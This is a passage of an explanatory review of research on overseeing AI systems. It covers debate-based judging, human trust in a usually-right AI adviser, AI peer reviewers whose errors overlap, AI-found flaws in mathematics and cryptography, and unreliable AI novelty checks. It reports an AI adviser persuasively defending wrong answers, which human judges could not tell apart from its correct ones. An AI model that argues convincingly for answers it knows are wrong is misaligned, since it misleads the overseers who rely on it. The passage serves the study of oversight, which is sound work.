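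Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Both models started with far more knowledge of these topics than the human judges had. For someone who only wanted correct answers, asking GPT-5.2 would have worked better than using the human judges.

Judging becomes harder as the gap in ability between the judge and the AI system widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

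### An adviser who is usually right

In most of these experiments, the single adviser defends a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. A real AI system chooses its own answer and is right much more often on many subjects. On those subjects, always agreeing with it is a strong strategy that any oversight method needs to beat.

In one version of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the AI system choose which answer to argue for. A judge who heard only that system was equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued back, the judge became much better at spotting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones, which is worthwhile for an overseer worried about wrongful approvals.

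Recchia and colleagues tested people in the same situation, using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI model's answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but would have scored 75% by always agreeing with it. The half who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to count as an overall benefit. But those who read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, and these are the errors an overseer most needs to catch. This comparison was not part of the original plan, so it needs a fresh test.

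The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web. All of them saw the model's answer and reasoning, and half also got a list of points to check, written by the model. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would help a non-expert, so a better list might have made a difference. Another ten people searched without seeing the model's answer and also scored 73%.

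After searching, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants may have trusted the model's conclusion more whenever they found support for any of its statements. For example, if an answer about contract law contained five true statements and one bad inference, someone who looked up only the true statements might trust the whole answer more.

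Showing people the model's answer first also makes their judgement less independent. If a person with a search engine is right 73% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 62% of two-choice questions and be right on 89% of those. An overseer could accept the answers they agree on and send the rest to an expert. But if the person has already seen the model's answer, their agreement is weaker evidence, like that of the followers in Goldman's example.

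These results come from old models and simple questions, and the experiments tried only basic forms of help. But the researchers knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method did better than people who only heard a modern AI model argue for its own answer.

### AI systems as referees

A journal editor may want criticism of a paper more than an answer to a question. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The AI reviewers could read the manuscript, the supplementary files and any code.

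| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best human referee for each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human referee for each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human referee, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. GPT-5.2 scored highest overall. Part of its lead may come from the rules, because AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms, while human referees made almost nine on average. Adding small corrections lowers a referee's score, even though the corrections may be useful to authors. Scientists who rated the same criticisms also agreed on their importance only 60% of the time.

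The first column of the table is the more worrying one for a non-expert. Between 14% and 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong or unclear. Authors can usually answer a mistaken criticism, and the scientists in this study could recognise one, but an overseer who doesn't know the field might reject sound work because of it. The AI reviewers often went wrong because they didn't know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material across long papers and extra files, or exaggerated minor issues.

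### Why three AI reviewers count as two

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing any human referee had said. Of these, 82% were correct and 48% met all three standards, so the AI reviewers noticed real problems that the human referees had missed.

The AI reviewers also repeated one another more than human referees did. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, and estimated that 21% of the pairs made the same point when both reviewers were AIs, compared with 3% when both were human.

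The gap is large, but these percentages exaggerate it because human reviews are longer. Two AI reviews with the average 4.2 criticisms each give about 18 pairs of criticisms, of which 21%, or nearly four, match. Two human reviews with 8.8 criticisms each give about 77 pairs, of which 3%, or between two and three, match. So two AI reviewers shared most of their points, while two human reviewers shared only about a quarter.

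This reduces what each additional AI reviewer contributes. A single AI reviewer made 27% of the points that a given human referee had made. If three AI reviewers each had a 27% chance of making any given point, independently of one another, together they would make

1 − 0.73³ = 61%

of the referee's points. In fact they made 46%, which is about what two independent reviewers would be expected to make (1 − 0.73² = 47%). Some of the shortfall would occur with people too, since every reviewer tends to find the easy problems.

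An editor can therefore gain from adding one AI reviewer to a panel of people. The AI reviewer repeated 27% of a human referee's points, while another human repeated 26%, so the AI added nearly as much variety. An editor who replaced all three people with AI reviewers would lose more than half of the specific human criticisms. The editor might also mistake an objection shared by all three AI reviewers for three separate opinions.

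### Errors that experts missed

AI systems have found serious mistakes in work that capable people had already checked. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work. It later found them in two of 137 newer papers (1.5%), compared with the eight or so expected at the earlier rate. Authors may have started checking their papers with AI before posting them, but the figures alone can't show that. Papers on arXiv need not have passed peer review, so in many cases only the authors had missed the error. Both rates leave out any errors the AI system failed to find.

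Cryptography provides a stronger example. HAWK, a method of signing digital documents, was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

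The problems that readers using AI models reported within hours in Masullo's draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis are another case.

Once someone points out a flaw, other people can often confirm it quickly, as they could with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. An unreliable assistant is still useful for pointing out flaws, because a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to check. A report of no flaws is much harder to interpret. If readers had spent eight hours on Masullo's draft and found no flaw, nobody would have accepted the theorem on that basis.

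In a made-up example, 30% of manuscripts contain a serious flaw. An AI reviewer reports the flaw in 60% of those manuscripts and wrongly reports one in 5% of the sound ones. When it reports a flaw, it is right 84% of the time. When it reports nothing, the chance that the manuscript is flawed falls from 30% to 15%, which is only modest reassurance.

Two more AI reviewers could reduce the remaining 15% chance of a flaw. It falls to 3% if they are as accurate as the first, make independent mistakes and also report nothing, but stays at 15% if they miss exactly what the first one missed. Overlap between AI reviewers' mistakes is therefore most harmful when an overseer wants to confirm that work is sound. Formal proofs avoid this problem in mathematics because the checker examines every step, but a reviewer of an ordinary paper can't guarantee such a complete check.

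### Judging novelty

AI systems that generate research ideas often use a language model to decide which ideas are new. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six models on this task. They used papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, choosing those whose reviewers had agreed on whether the idea was original. In some tests, they showed a model one idea judged original and one judged unoriginal, and asked which was more novel.

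Small changes to the instructions had large effects. In one test, the researchers added a statement to the instructions that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, without saying which. This could change a model's verdict on more than half of the pairs and move its accuracy by over 50 percentage points, sometimes to below chance. When models judged one idea at a time, leaving out a warning against trivial ideas raised GPT-5.4's score from 67 to 77 out of 100 but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 81 to 74.

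Human reviewers labelled these papers, and they can be wrong about novelty too. But labelling errors don't explain the instability, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. Giving the models summaries of related papers or more time to reason helped little.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested novelty checks on disguised copies of published papers, which a good check should reject. Some copies were only reworded, while others rebuilt the paper's argument from a different starting point. The, checks were also tested on ideas they should accept, which AI had generated from older papers and which matched work that researchers went on to publish. The existing checks that rejected the most copies also tended to reject the most good ideas, so their apparent success came partly from being stricter overall.

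The researchers then built their own check, ClaimNov, which splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with claims from earlier papers, much as a patent examiner does. ClaimNov caught 97% of the copies and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of the good ideas. It could also recognise that a proposal was partly old. When the researchers inserted one existing contribution into each of 100 new proposals, ClaimNov still accepted 91, compared with 76 for the best existing check.

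The test made finding the original much easier than usual, because ClaimNov had to search at most 20 papers for each copy and the original was always among them. ClaimNov may have largely solved the problem of comparing a copy with its original, but a patent examiner or referee also has to find the right document among millions, which was the harder part for the models that Gupta and Pruthi tested.

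An idea can also be new without being worth pursuing. In *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models each read seven recent papers, proposed follow-up experiments and ranked them. Other AI systems then carried out the experiments, and AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 to be sound, valuable and new. But there was no clear evidence that a model's top-ranked experiment was better than the first one it wrote down. With only seven papers and AI judges, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to pick out the best ideas.

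Finding a flaw, confirming that work is sound and recognising novelty are different abilities. An AI system can find a flaw by looking in the right place once, and a non-expert can sometimes verify what it found. But the system would have to catch nearly every serious flaw to confirm that the work is sound, and search nearly all earlier work to confirm that it is new. If a model has exposed errors in published mathematics, an overseer has some reason to trust its criticisms, but an overseer who relies on its approval needs separate evidence of how often it misses flaws or earlier work.
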